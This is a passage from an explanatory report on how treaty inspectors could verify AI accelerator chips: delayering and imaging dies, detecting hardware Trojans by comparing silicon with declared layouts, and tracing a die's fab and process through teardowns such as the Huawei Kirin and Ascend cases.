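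Finally, the laboratory could divide up the imaging of a single layer, either by using a many-beam microscope or by slicing the chip from top to bottom and putting the pieces in different microscopes. Slicing destroys a strip of circuitry along each cut, so the laboratory would need a second copy of the chip, cut in different places, to fill the gaps. Baker and colleagues cite machines that write photomasks with 260,000 beams as evidence that far more beams are possible. Those machines only draw patterns, however, and recording images would also require a way to tell which beam each returning electron came from.

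Examining three copies of each of 20 layers takes 60 dies, nearly a whole wafer, and the laboratory would need 60 microscopes to photograph them all at once. Using more copies shortens the wait for a result but doesn't reduce the total work, which here triples to about 120 days of microscope time. To examine more chips in a year, the same laboratory would need a faster microscope. Principe, Russell and colleagues put the price of the 91-beam model in the millions of dollars and note that it doesn't delayer the chip.

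### Marking wires with software

The next step is to turn the pictures into a list of connections. Engineers once did this by hand, crawling over printed images to trace the wires. Software now labels each pixel as metal or background, a task called segmentation, and finds the vias separately.

An image-analysis program that works on one chip often fails on the next because the shapes, materials and microscope settings differ. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) addressed this by retraining Segment Anything Model 2, an image model from Meta, on pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structure sizes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. Part of the training directly penalised broken or false connections, because a wire traced a pixel too wide does no harm unless it touches its neighbour.

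They counted four kinds of error: wires that the software broke, joined, missed or falsely detected. When they trained the model on seven chips and tested it on other images of the same chips, it made 0.72 errors per 100 wires, against 4.44 for the best earlier method they tried. On seven chips not in its training data, it made 5.53 per 100, against 22.25 for the best alternative. A final version trained on all 14 chips made 119 errors on 19,088 wires, or 0.62 per 100.

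An inspecting body could train on images from the declared fab's own process, so it might get an error rate near the lowest figure, 0.62%. On a die with a billion wires, that rate would still leave 6.2 million errors, and a person who fixed one every ten seconds would need more than eight working years to fix them all. Current accelerators also have thinner wires than any of the 14 chips, which makes the wires harder to tell apart.

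Many of the worst errors came from sample preparation. In some images, delayering had worn wires down to their outlines or torn out vias. In others, dark halos around the vias led the model to show a wire as broken. Cleaner delayering might therefore reduce errors as much as better software. Gehrmann and colleagues also found that each chip added to the training set improved results on unfamiliar chips, with no sign yet of a limit.

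Analyzing the images of one full layer of an H100-sized die would take a single H100 about four and a half years. The model takes 0.92 seconds on one H100 to process a patch 512 pixels square, and the layer has about 150 million patches at 5 nm per pixel with a 10% overlap. A thousand H100s would finish in under two days, so analysis could take about as long as imaging. The time per patch falls to 0.4 seconds if the model starts from two marked points instead of five, and a smaller model might be enough for a process whose appearance the laboratory already knows.

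### Recovering the circuit

Wires and vias show what connects to what, but the laboratory also has to identify the logic gates. Designers build most digital circuits from a library of standard cells, so software can compare each part of the transistor layer with pictures of known cells. If the library is unknown, the software can group similar-looking cells, and an engineer can work out the function of one cell in each group. The laboratory can also trace the transistors in a cell and deduce its function from how they connect.

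The result is a netlist, a list of every gate and its connections. An accelerator's netlist would have billions of entries, with no labels showing which gates belong to a multiplier and which to a memory controller. Further software divides the netlist into blocks, finds groups of wires that together carry numbers, and compares the blocks with known circuits. Hepp and colleagues describe this stage as exploratory, because the right method depends on the chip and what the analyst wants to know.

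Errors carry over from each step to the next, so dust on one tile can become a broken wire in the segmentation and then a missing input in the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that people will still have to correct the software's output. But the papers they cite against full automation date from 2018 and 2020, and gains since then suggest the amount of correction will keep falling.

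Published research also lags well behind current chips. Most of the papers that name a manufacturing process cover 180 to 28 nm chips, which reached the market between 1999 and 2010. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with fin-shaped transistors, the type in the H100, and none on the gate-all-around transistors that are replacing them. They also tested the 30 sets of software or data that researchers had released, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. Companies and intelligence agencies may be able to do much more than researchers have published, but parties to a treaty would want methods that both sides can test.

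An inspector who has the declared layout can avoid much of this work by comparing the images with it directly. Full extraction matters most when the inspector doubts that the layout matches the circuit the designer claims.

### Power wiring on the back

In most chips, power and signals share the wiring on the front of the die. Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 processes move the main power wires to the back. The fab builds the transistors and signal wiring, then bonds the wafer face down to a blank wafer. It grinds away nearly all the original silicon and adds the power wiring to the exposed side.

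Such a chip has metal on both sides of its transistors, so a laboratory can no longer reach them by removing plain silicon from the back, as Puschner and colleagues did. It has to remove the power wiring layer by layer, or go in from the front through the blank wafer and all the signal layers.

Power wires are wide enough to image at 20 nm per pixel, so each additional layer would take the fast single beam only about six hours. The contacts where the power wires meet the transistors are much smaller and need the finest resolution. Tracing signals should become easier because the front layers no longer contain power lines.

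### Stacked dies

Stacking puts one die on another, so a laboratory may have twice as many layers to remove and photograph. If small solder balls join the dies, the laboratory can often separate them with heat or grind through the gap. Hybrid bonding leaves no gap, because the fab presses polished surfaces together until the copper pads and the insulation around them fuse. The laboratory has to grind away one die to reach the other.

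Extra copies also help when two dies are stacked. If the dies face each other, their wiring is in the middle of the stack and their transistors are towards the outside. A laboratory could grind one copy from the top and another from the bottom, so that it reaches a different set of transistors first in each. If both dies face the same way, one set of transistors lies deeper in the stack, under the wiring or silicon of the other die.

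AMD's MI300X accelerator already uses hybrid bonding to stack its computing dies on dies that handle memory and communication. Phone processors are also moving toward stacked dies. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro showed that its lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Designers choose what goes in each die, so a violator could put undeclared arithmetic units in a lower die, where a photograph of the upper one wouldn't reveal them.

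An inspector could avoid most of the difficulty by sampling wafers before the fab bonds them, while each die is still separate. But the fab might then bond different dies from the ones it presented, so the inspector would also need to sample some finished stacks and grind far enough into each to recognise both designs.

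## Comparing the silicon with the declared layout

After imaging a die, an inspector has to decide whether the images match the declared design. How closely they have to match depends on the violation the inspector is looking for.

### Four levels of match

A die matches its declaration at the product level if it has the declared size, contacts and grid on the wafer. The inspector can check these from a photograph, but a different chip could share all three.

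A match at the block level means that the large parts of the chip have the declared sizes and positions. These parts include memory arrays, the circuits that connect to other chips, and areas of general logic. Infrared images taken through the back of the die are sharp enough to show these blocks.

At the cell level, the silicon matches the declared layout if every standard cell has the declared type and position. A standard cell library typically contains a few hundred types, and a large chip uses some of them millions of times. An electron microscope can photograph the cells once the laboratory has exposed the layer that holds them.

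A chip matches the declared layout at the level of transistors and wires if every transistor and connection is as the layout shows. The laboratory has to photograph all the layers to check this.

The table uses the earlier estimates for an 814 mm² die and leaves out the time for delayering.

| Level of match | Images needed | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same product | One photograph | Almost everything under the surface |
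| Same large blocks | About 12 infrared frames | The circuits inside each block |
| Same standard cells | One layer in an electron microscope, 3.8 days with a fast single beam | The wires between cells |
| Same transistors and wires | About 20 layers, 40 days with the same beam | Changes that don't affect visible shapes |

Comparing blocks would almost certainly reveal an undeclared accelerator in a production lot of network switches. A small change in a security circuit would show only in the cells or wires. Surplus wafers of a declared design would match the declared layout at every level. An inspector can mix levels, for example by checking the blocks across the whole die but the wires only in the security circuit.

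### Why printed shapes differ from drawn ones

Designers usually deliver a layout as a GDSII file. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) explains, for superconducting chips, that such a file describes each repeated structure, or cell, once and then refers to it wherever it occurs. An inspector can use these references as a list of where every copy of each cell should be.

The silicon never exactly matches the layout file. Light blurs the mask's pattern, so corners come out rounded and the ends of lines fall short. Fabs compensate with optical proximity correction, in which software distorts the shapes on the mask to bring the printed result closer to the drawing. It might add a small square at a corner, or widen a line that would otherwise print too thin. The mask can therefore look quite unlike the layout, so the inspector should compare the die with the drawn shapes, or with a simulation of how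 they will print, and allow some tolerance at the edges.

Fabs also add fill, pieces of metal with no electrical function, to even out the density of the layout. Without it, dense and sparse areas would wear down at different rates during polishing. If the designer's file doesn't include the fill, a simple comparison would flag every piece. On the finest layers, the fab may print long lines and cut them afterwards, which leaves stubs that the designer didn't draw. Some processes print the whole design slightly smaller than drawn.

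An inspector should ask for the final layout file, with the fill included, and check the fill too, because a violator could add working circuitry in the same places. Most fill connects to nothing, so the inspector should examine more closely any piece with vias leading into the circuit.

### Aligning the images and flagging differences

Puschner and colleagues compared chips with their layouts cell by cell. Their software reads the position and type of every cell from the layout file. The microscope images the chip from behind, so the software flips the stitched image to match the layout. Small stitching errors also make the image slightly trapezoidal, which the software corrects with a perspective transformation, much as a phone straightens a photo of a page taken at an angle. It then cuts out a small picture of each cell and labels it with the type given in the layout.

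A large accelerator would need more local corrections, because stitching errors can add up to several times the spacing of its finest wires. The layout is an accurate map of the chip, so the software can keep errors from accumulating by aligning each tile with it separately. Memory arrays need extra care because a tile from the middle of an array matches the layout equally well when shifted by one repeat of the pattern.

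Puschner and colleagues used different tests for working cells and filler cells, which only occupy unused space. Where the layout shows filler, their software looks for vias, because working cells have them and filler doesn't. For a working cell, it compares the image with that of another cell of the same type and flags the cell if the two differ too much. Where that isn't enough, it reduces both images to their vias and compares those.

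This method takes its reference pictures from the chip itself, so it doesn't need drawings of what is inside each cell. The layout files that Puschner, Moos and colleagues released in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain only cell outlines and anonymised names. A treaty inspector would still have to check one reference cell of each type against a trusted drawing, but that means a few hundred checks instead of billions.

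Counting mismatched pixels is a poor way to compare wires, because many mismatches don't affect the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues recommend a measure that counts only electrically significant differences, such as broken or joined wires, and note that few researchers have adopted it.

Even that measure would produce many false alarms on a large die, because software like that of Gehrmann and colleagues would make about 6.2 million errors on a billion wires. If the errors were random and the inspector followed up only differences that appeared on two copies of the die, about 38,000 would remain, and a third copy would reduce that to about 240. The real numbers would be higher, because some errors recur on every copy. The inspector would also miss any real change that the software failed to detect on even one copy.

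### The 2023 test on four chips

The main public test of this comparison is the 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues. They used chips from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes that team member Thorben Moos had designed during doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team couldn't add hidden circuits to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. This creates the same kind of mismatch between file and silicon. The "blue team" that searched for the changes did not know what or where they were.

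Moos, as the "red team", made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout file. Four changes put filler where the silicon had a working cell, which imitates a chip with added logic. The other six substituted the wrong type of cell, which imitates a chip with replaced cells. The four chips had 3.41 million cells including filler, so the 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000. The university puts the number of standard cells examined at more than 1.5 million.

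| Process | Cells, including filler | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 on the three older processes. At 28 nm, it found every added cell but missed half of the replacements. Added cells are easier to find because the software only has to detect that something is there, whereas finding a replacement means distinguishing between two types of working cell that can look much alike.

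The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, so only about one flag in 15 was a real change. One person spending a minute on each flag could check them all in little more than a working day. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. The comparison took two to five hours per chip, much less than the 23 to 53 hours of imaging.

Poor images were one reason for the misses on the 28 nm chip. Its cells are so small that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of them, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The team expected a clean room, microscopes designed for chips, and machine learning to improve the results.

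These results are encouraging, but they rest on few changes. Finding 30 out of 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses nearly 10% of changes. Moos placed the changes at random, while a violator would choose those hardest to see. The experiment didn't test changes to the wiring.

### A new analysis of the same images

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these images with a different method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits.) They represented each cell by the positions of its vias, and averaged 50 copies of each type to reduce noise. Their software then compared each cell with the averages for its declared type and for other types, and flagged it only if another type fitted clearly better. Dust usually makes a cell match every type less well, so it is less likely to cause a false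 alarm.

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the 2023 team had missed. False alarms for replacements fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old and new methods together, since they fail for different reasons. Analysing the 28 nm chip took a little over a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual work.

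This improves the analysis but is not an independent replication, because the chips and altered cells were the same. The method still needs a blind test on new images.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that some changes to cells are barely visible, and that better images alone won't solve this as processes shrink. They propose that designers avoid the cells that are hardest to tell apart. In a trial design at 28 nm, doing so increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An agreement could require designers to avoid these cells in security circuits with almost no increase in area or power, provided the parties settled this before the design was finished.

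The false alarms would be manageable even on a much larger chip. On a hypothetical accelerator with two billion cells and the same false-alarm rates as the 28 nm chip, the 2023 method would flag about 467,000 unaltered cells as replacements, and the 2026 method about 124,000. A person spending ten seconds on each cell would need 32 working weeks to check the first set and about nine to check the second. Several people could share the work, and a second copy of the die would remove most of the flags caused by dust.

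### Tests below 28 nm

Current accelerators are made on processes several generations beyond 28 nm, and no public test on this scale covers them. Karadağ and colleagues go further and say that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes, though the review they cite for this dates from 2021. The closest published result is probably the X-ray comparison that Holler and colleagues made on a tiny part of a 16 nm chip.

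*Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* is an interim report on RESEC, a project that aims to develop a complete reverse-engineering method for chips at 40 nm and below. The researchers tried the method on a design with experimental Trojans.

A shortage of images slows this research. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), delayering and photographing even one chip takes so long that a single organisation struggles to collect enough data to train good models. The paper considers federated learning, in which each organisation trains a shared model on its own images and passes on only the model updates. This could suit laboratories in rival states, which would be reluctant to exchange images of secret designs. Each laboratory would have to guard against another corrupting the shared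 model.

A cell-level comparison on a five-nanometre chip is plausible but untested. Suitable microscopes exist, and the software has improved since 2023. But the cells are smaller, each speck of dust hides more of them, and the laboratory has to expose a thinner layer evenly across a much larger die.

### The dispute over finished chips

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that it is infeasible to verify a finished chip above a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity. Non-destructive imaging can't show tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and a state that destroys a chip to examine it can no longer use it. They add that no known test proves two chips identical, so even dozens of clean samples can't guarantee that the next chip has no backdoor. They see more hope in chips that both sides build together,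 but expect strong resistance from the companies and governments involved, because joint supervision could reveal trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues believe that delayering a random sample could work when the inspecting side doesn't trust the designers and manufacturers, as in an agreement between the United States and China. They say it might require extensive disclosure of designs, and they are cautious about what it would achieve. They regard the security features of AI chips as a severe and unsolved problem, and think that fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

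The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues ask whether a state can trust the particular chips it will use, while Baker and colleagues ask whether a violator has altered a substantial share of a large number of chips. In a footnote, Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection could greatly constrain a violator who has to alter many chips. Their objection applies where altering one chip is enough, for instance if that chip, placed among trusted ones, would let an outsider read large amounts of sensitive data. In 2023, Baker had already set a goal that avoids this case, which was to verify that "not many" AI chips lack the required features.

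At the example fab, the inspector's yearly sample of 72 dies has a 95% chance of including an altered accelerator if the violator altered 100,000 of the 2.4 million declared ones. The chance falls to 0.003% if the violator altered only one, and the inspector would have to destroy 95% of the fab's output to raise it to 95%.

Choosing chips at random can help keep altered ones out of a small group. Suppose the parties need 1,000 accelerators for a data centre that both will rely on, and draw them at random from the year's output. A single altered chip would have only a 0.04% chance of being in the group. But if the violator altered 2,400 chips, the group would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, while the sample of 72 dies would have only a 7% chance. The inspector would have to take apart about 3,000 dies for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

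The point about identical chips is weaker when the violator changes the design through the masks. If the inspector knows that every die in a lot came from the same masks, examining one die supports a conclusion about the others without a test of whether they are identical. The inspector has to learn this from the fab's records or by watching production, and it doesn't rule out that someone altered an individual chip after manufacture.

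What an inspector can confirm also depends on how finely the chip is compared with the layout. Harack and colleagues' objections mostly don't apply at the block level, because infrared imaging leaves the chip usable. An inspector can examine the chips a customer will receive and show that two of them match block by block. At the cell level, the inspector has to destroy the die, and the evidence covers processes only down to 28 nm. At the level of transistors and wires, nobody has published a complete comparison for a modern accelerator.

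The cost and slowness of destructive analysis matter less to a treaty inspector than to an ordinary buyer. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that destructive methods give strong evidence but need expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time. Laboratories therefore usually reserve them for small samples, high-risk lots and devices already under suspicion. This limit is a serious drawback for a company that wants to trust every chip it installs, but an inspector could learn a good deal from 72 dies a year.

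Harack and colleagues suggest more research on the practical limits of verifying finished chips. The most useful experiment would probably repeat the 2023 test on a five-nanometre accelerator, with a red team free to choose the changes it thought hardest to find.

### A declared layout that is misleading

Both the 2023 experiment and the 2026 analysis assume that the original layout can be trusted. This is reasonable for a company that designed a chip and worries about what the factory did to it. Under a treaty, however, the designer may be the suspect. A backdoor in the declared layout would appear in the silicon exactly as drawn, so comparing the two would show no mismatch.

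If the fab gives the inspector one layout and makes its masks from another, images of the silicon won't match the declared layout. But the comparison can't reveal that an accurate layout contains an undisclosed function, or that a chip described as a network switch is something else.

The inspector therefore has to check the design as well as the die. Chip companies already have software for part of this work. One program extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the designer's netlist. Another, called an equivalence checker, tests whether the netlist does the same thing as the more readable code the engineers wrote first. An inspector could run both without a laboratory, and would need to do so only once for each design. These checks become much harder as designs grow, so the inspector would have to divide a large chip into blocks.

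Checking the engineers' code itself for a backdoor is harder. Ordinary testing can easily miss one. If a hidden function responded to only one 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to find it. So reviewers have to read the design and work out what each part is for.

A small module dedicated to security is much easier to review than a whole accelerator. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended such modules, but leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's did not have one in 2025. Their security functions ran on a processor that also handled other tasks, which gives reviewers more to read.

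Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to do many such checks during design. Starting early would give inspectors access to the engineers' code and their reasons for each decision, and the designer could still fix problems cheaply. But it would also expose more of the company's plans.

Even an honest designer's file can be incomplete, because the designer may have only the outlines of blocks bought from other companies and of standard cells, which often come from the fab's own library. In that case, the fab inserts the full drawings shortly before it makes the masks. The inspector would need the fab's merged file, and would have to review the purchased blocks separately or accept them on trust.

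Companies also revise chips after the first production run, often by changing only a few of the metal masks. A die from the new version would not match the old layout, even though nobody had cheated. The fab should therefore declare each revision before production of it starts. Software can then compare the old and new layout files and list every changed shape, so reviewers who approved the first version need to examine only the changes and the circuits they affect.

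## Working out which fab and process made a die

A die that matches its declared layout could still come from an undeclared fab. An inspector who takes a wafer inside a fab knows where it was made, but an agreement would also cover chips in data centres and on the open market. If no declared fab runs the process used to make such a chip, an undeclared fab probably exists. If a declared fab made the chip but has no record of it, the fab has been hiding production.

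Commercial firms already trace chips this way. TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes apart new products and sells its findings, and the research firm SemiAnalysis now runs a competing laboratory. Some of their best-known work concerns Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI accelerators. Since 15 September 2020, US export controls have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei's main alternative is SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, so analysts want to know whether TSMC or SMIC made each new Huawei chip.

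### Dimensions set by the process

Each manufacturing process has its own minimum dimensions, and the fab gives designers rules and standard cells that fit them. Analysts mainly measure pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, such as transistor gates (gate pitch) or wires on one layer (metal pitch). Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard cells.

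To measure these, a laboratory cuts thin slices of the die and photographs them in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. The laboratory needs two cuts at right angles because the wires on alternate layers run in different directions. Preparing and photographing these slices is far less work than delayering a whole die.

The lowest layers are the most informative, because the process and its cell library largely fix their pitches. Designers have more freedom in the upper layers. In their SemiAnalysis teardown, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) note that two phone processors from the same process can have very different upper layers.

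Analysts also commonly measure the memory cell that stores one bit. Fabs optimise its layout, and a processor contains millions of copies, so it is easy to measure. But rival processes can have cells of nearly the same size. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest cell in N+3, SMIC's newest process, covers 0.026 µm², close to the cell area in Samsung's 7 nm and 5 nm processes and slightly less than in TSMC's 7 nm and 6 nm processes.

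### Materials, marks and date codes

An electron beam makes each element in a slice give off X-rays of characteristic energies, so a laboratory can map the slice's materials. Fabs choose different materials. For example, Intel used cobalt for the lowest wires of its 10 nm process, where most of its rivals used copper.

The same technique can catch mistakes. Ahmad and Wagner aimed one cut at a chip's graphics logic and found what looked like an unusual cell library, with three fins of one transistor type and five of the other in each row. The X-rays showed that the cut had landed in a neighboring memory block. An analyst who missed this could have compared the memory's dimensions with those of another process's logic.

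Many dies also carry printed marks. Designers often put a part number in one of the metal layers, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026) identifies the die and package of a Huawei phone processor by the same number, Hi36D0-GFCV100. Scanners line up each layer using alignment marks, most of which lie in the scribe lines beside the fab's test structures. On an uncut wafer, an inspector can compare these marks and test structures with known examples from the same fab. Sawing the wafer into dies destroys most of them, though fragments sometimes survive at the edge of a die.

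The package usually has a code for the week of assembly. This gives the latest date the fab could have made the die, but not the earliest, because dies can sit in storage for years. A code from before a ban is therefore good evidence that the fab made the die legally, but if the code is from after the ban, the fab could have made the die either before or after it.

An analyst has to consider how easily someone could fake each sign of a die's origin. A packaging plant can print any date on the package, and a designer can put a false part number on a mask at almost no cost. Faking a gate pitch would take years, because it would require developing a different process with new design rules and new cells.

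### SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030

When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 phone processor, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had made it with a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of its existing 7 nm process, N+2. TechInsights took one of the chips from a Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the chip's structure and dimensions matched N+3, a scaled-down successor to N+2, but that N+3 was still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

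Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements six months later. For comparison, they also took apart a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made with TSMC's N6 process. The table gives their main figures in nanometres, some of them calculated from the percentage differences they report. Metal 0 is the lowest layer of wires.

| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
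| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Metal 0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Metal 1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Metal 2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Metal 3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

A laboratory that measured only gate pitch and metal 2 could not tell N+3 from N6. Metal 1 separates them easily, because N6 has one metal 1 wire for each gate while N+3 has three for every two gates. This ratio also doesn't depend on the microscope's calibration. If the magnification were off by 2%, a 57 nm pitch would appear as 58 nm, but the ratio would stay the same.

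The ratio rules out N6 but doesn't prove that SMIC made the chip, since TSMC used three wires for every two gates in its 5 nm processes and Samsung still does in some of its newest ones. N+2 and N+3 also have the same ratio, so the analyst needs the absolute sizes to tell them apart. Gate pitch and cell height are both about 9.5% smaller in N+3 than in N+2, a much larger difference than a 2% calibration error.

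Some of the published figures are not independent evidence. Ahmad and Wagner give a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6, using a standard formula based on the areas of two common cells. The gate pitches are equal, so the difference comes entirely from cell height: 107.7 × 240/228 = 113.4. Treating cell height and density as separate signs of origin would count the same measurement twice.

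A smaller minimum pitch also doesn't always mean a higher transistor density. N+3's wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's current laptop chips, which use its 18A process. But N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than 18A's densest cell library, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*.

Ahmad and Wagner caution that their fin dimensions are approximate because they come from a handful of cuts. They also measured metal 2 on the TSMC chip at about 43 nm, and attribute the difference from the usual 40 nm to sparse wiring in that area. A 3 nm error on that layer would be enough to confuse N+2 with N+3, so an inspector should rely on several features and several cuts.

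### A disagreement between the two firms

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis agree that the Kirin 9030 comes from SMIC's N+3 process but seem to disagree about how much SMIC changed the transistors. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights believes that fin pitch, gate pitch and basic transistor geometry did not improve much from N+2. Ahmad and Wagner report a 9.5% reduction in gate pitch.

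This may be partly a matter of wording, since 9.5% is small compared with the 19% reduction that Ahmad and Wagner found in metal 0. The firms may also have used different N+2 chips as a baseline. Ahmad and Wagner relied on another analyst's photograph of the Kirin 9030's predecessor instead of taking one apart themselves. Publishing the raw measurements would settle the question, but TechInsights gives its detailed figures only to subscribers.

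The disagreement doesn't affect who made the chip. TechInsights named the process in December 2025. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covered the structure and materials, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* then reconstructed the sequence of manufacturing steps. An inspector who only needs to identify the process could stop after the first of these stages.

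Export controls had already made SMIC the most likely manufacturer, so the firms' agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be in a blind test. A treaty body could run such a test by giving several laboratories unlabelled dies from known fabs.

### One process in several fabs

A die's dimensions can identify the process that made it but not necessarily the fab, because a company can run the same process in several buildings or license it to another company. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Dies from the two companies could then have the same pitches, and an inspector who found an N+3 die could no longer assume that SMIC had made it.

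Telling the two apart would require subtler evidence, such as electrical differences. It would also require known samples from each fab, and a secret fab would not provide them.

A cross-section also can't reliably show which kind of scanner printed a layer, so an inspector shouldn't expect a die alone to prove that a fab has an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's narrowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which fits quadruple patterning. This technique uses older deep-ultraviolet scanners to print lines four times as densely as a single exposure would allow. TSMC's N6 uses EUV scanners for some layers, but Ahmad and Wagner did not try to identify those layers from their images.

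### The Kirin 9006C and a date before the ban

Huawei advertised its Qingyun L540 laptop as having a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C. SMIC had recently surprised outsiders by mass-producing a 7 nm chip for Huawei, and Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* presumed that SMIC had made the Kirin 9006C too.

TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and concluded "with high confidence" that TSMC had made the processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* gives three reasons. The package resembled that of the Kirin 9000, an earlier TSMC-made chip. The die had the same wiring layers and process as the Kirin 9000. The package dated from week 35 of 2020, in late August, about three weeks before the ban took effect. AJOT's *Huawei teardown shows 5nm chip made in Taiwan not China*, which carries Bloomberg's account, says the finding countered speculation about a leap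 in SMIC's technology.

The wiring is the strongest evidence because TechInsights had already analysed the Kirin 9000 and could compare the two chips directly. The date code would be weak on its own, but it fits the other evidence and explains how Huawei could still have a TSMC chip. Examining one laptop was enough to show that Huawei's 5 nm label did not mean SMIC had a 5 nm process, but not how many such chips Huawei had in storage.

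### From an Ascend 910B to Sophgo

In 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI accelerator, and concluded that TSMC had made a die inside it. Earlier reports had credited SMIC with making the 910B. According to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, the chip came from an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC triggering US export control investigation* reported TechInsights' finding in October 2024.

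This time there was no published date code to confirm or rule out a violation. *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) noted that TSMC could have made and shipped the dies before the ban, since it had produced the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until 2020.

TSMC's own records provided a better explanation. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei AI* reports that TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. TSMC then matched the die to a design ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC says more cautiously that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or its product.

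The teardown identified the fab, whose customer records identified the buyer. An outside laboratory could not have identified the buyer on its own, because it had no access to Sophgo's layout file. A treaty inspector could identify both the fab and the buyer if the fab had to deposit every layout before production.

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Much of the public account of the match comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). But the US government acted on the finding. In November 2024, it ordered TSMC to stop shipments to China of AI chips with 7 nm or more advanced designs, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei.

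### The unresolved case against TSMC

The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke its rules, according to Claims Journal. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Twice that is about $1 billion, the size of the penalty Reuters' sources had described.

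TSMC does not appear to have paid a $1 billion fine. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau described a $252 million settlement with another company as its second-highest penalty ever (BIS, 2026). The highest that Reuters had reported was $300 million, in 2023. In August 2026, the House committee's chairman still called the TSMC penalty "potential".

The case also led to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, under which a chipmaker must presume that any logic chip made with a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that chipmakers can no longer rely only on a customer's description of a chip's performance. They need attestations from designers or packaging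 companies that the US government has vetted.

It is unclear whether the whole rule still applies, because it relies on a worldwide licence requirement from another regulation, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House committee's chairman asked the department to confirm that the requirement still covers chipmakers, but noted that, as far as the committee knew, chipmakers had continued to follow the rule. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the gap a loophole that could let companies like Huawei divert chips again (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

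### TSMC dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910C

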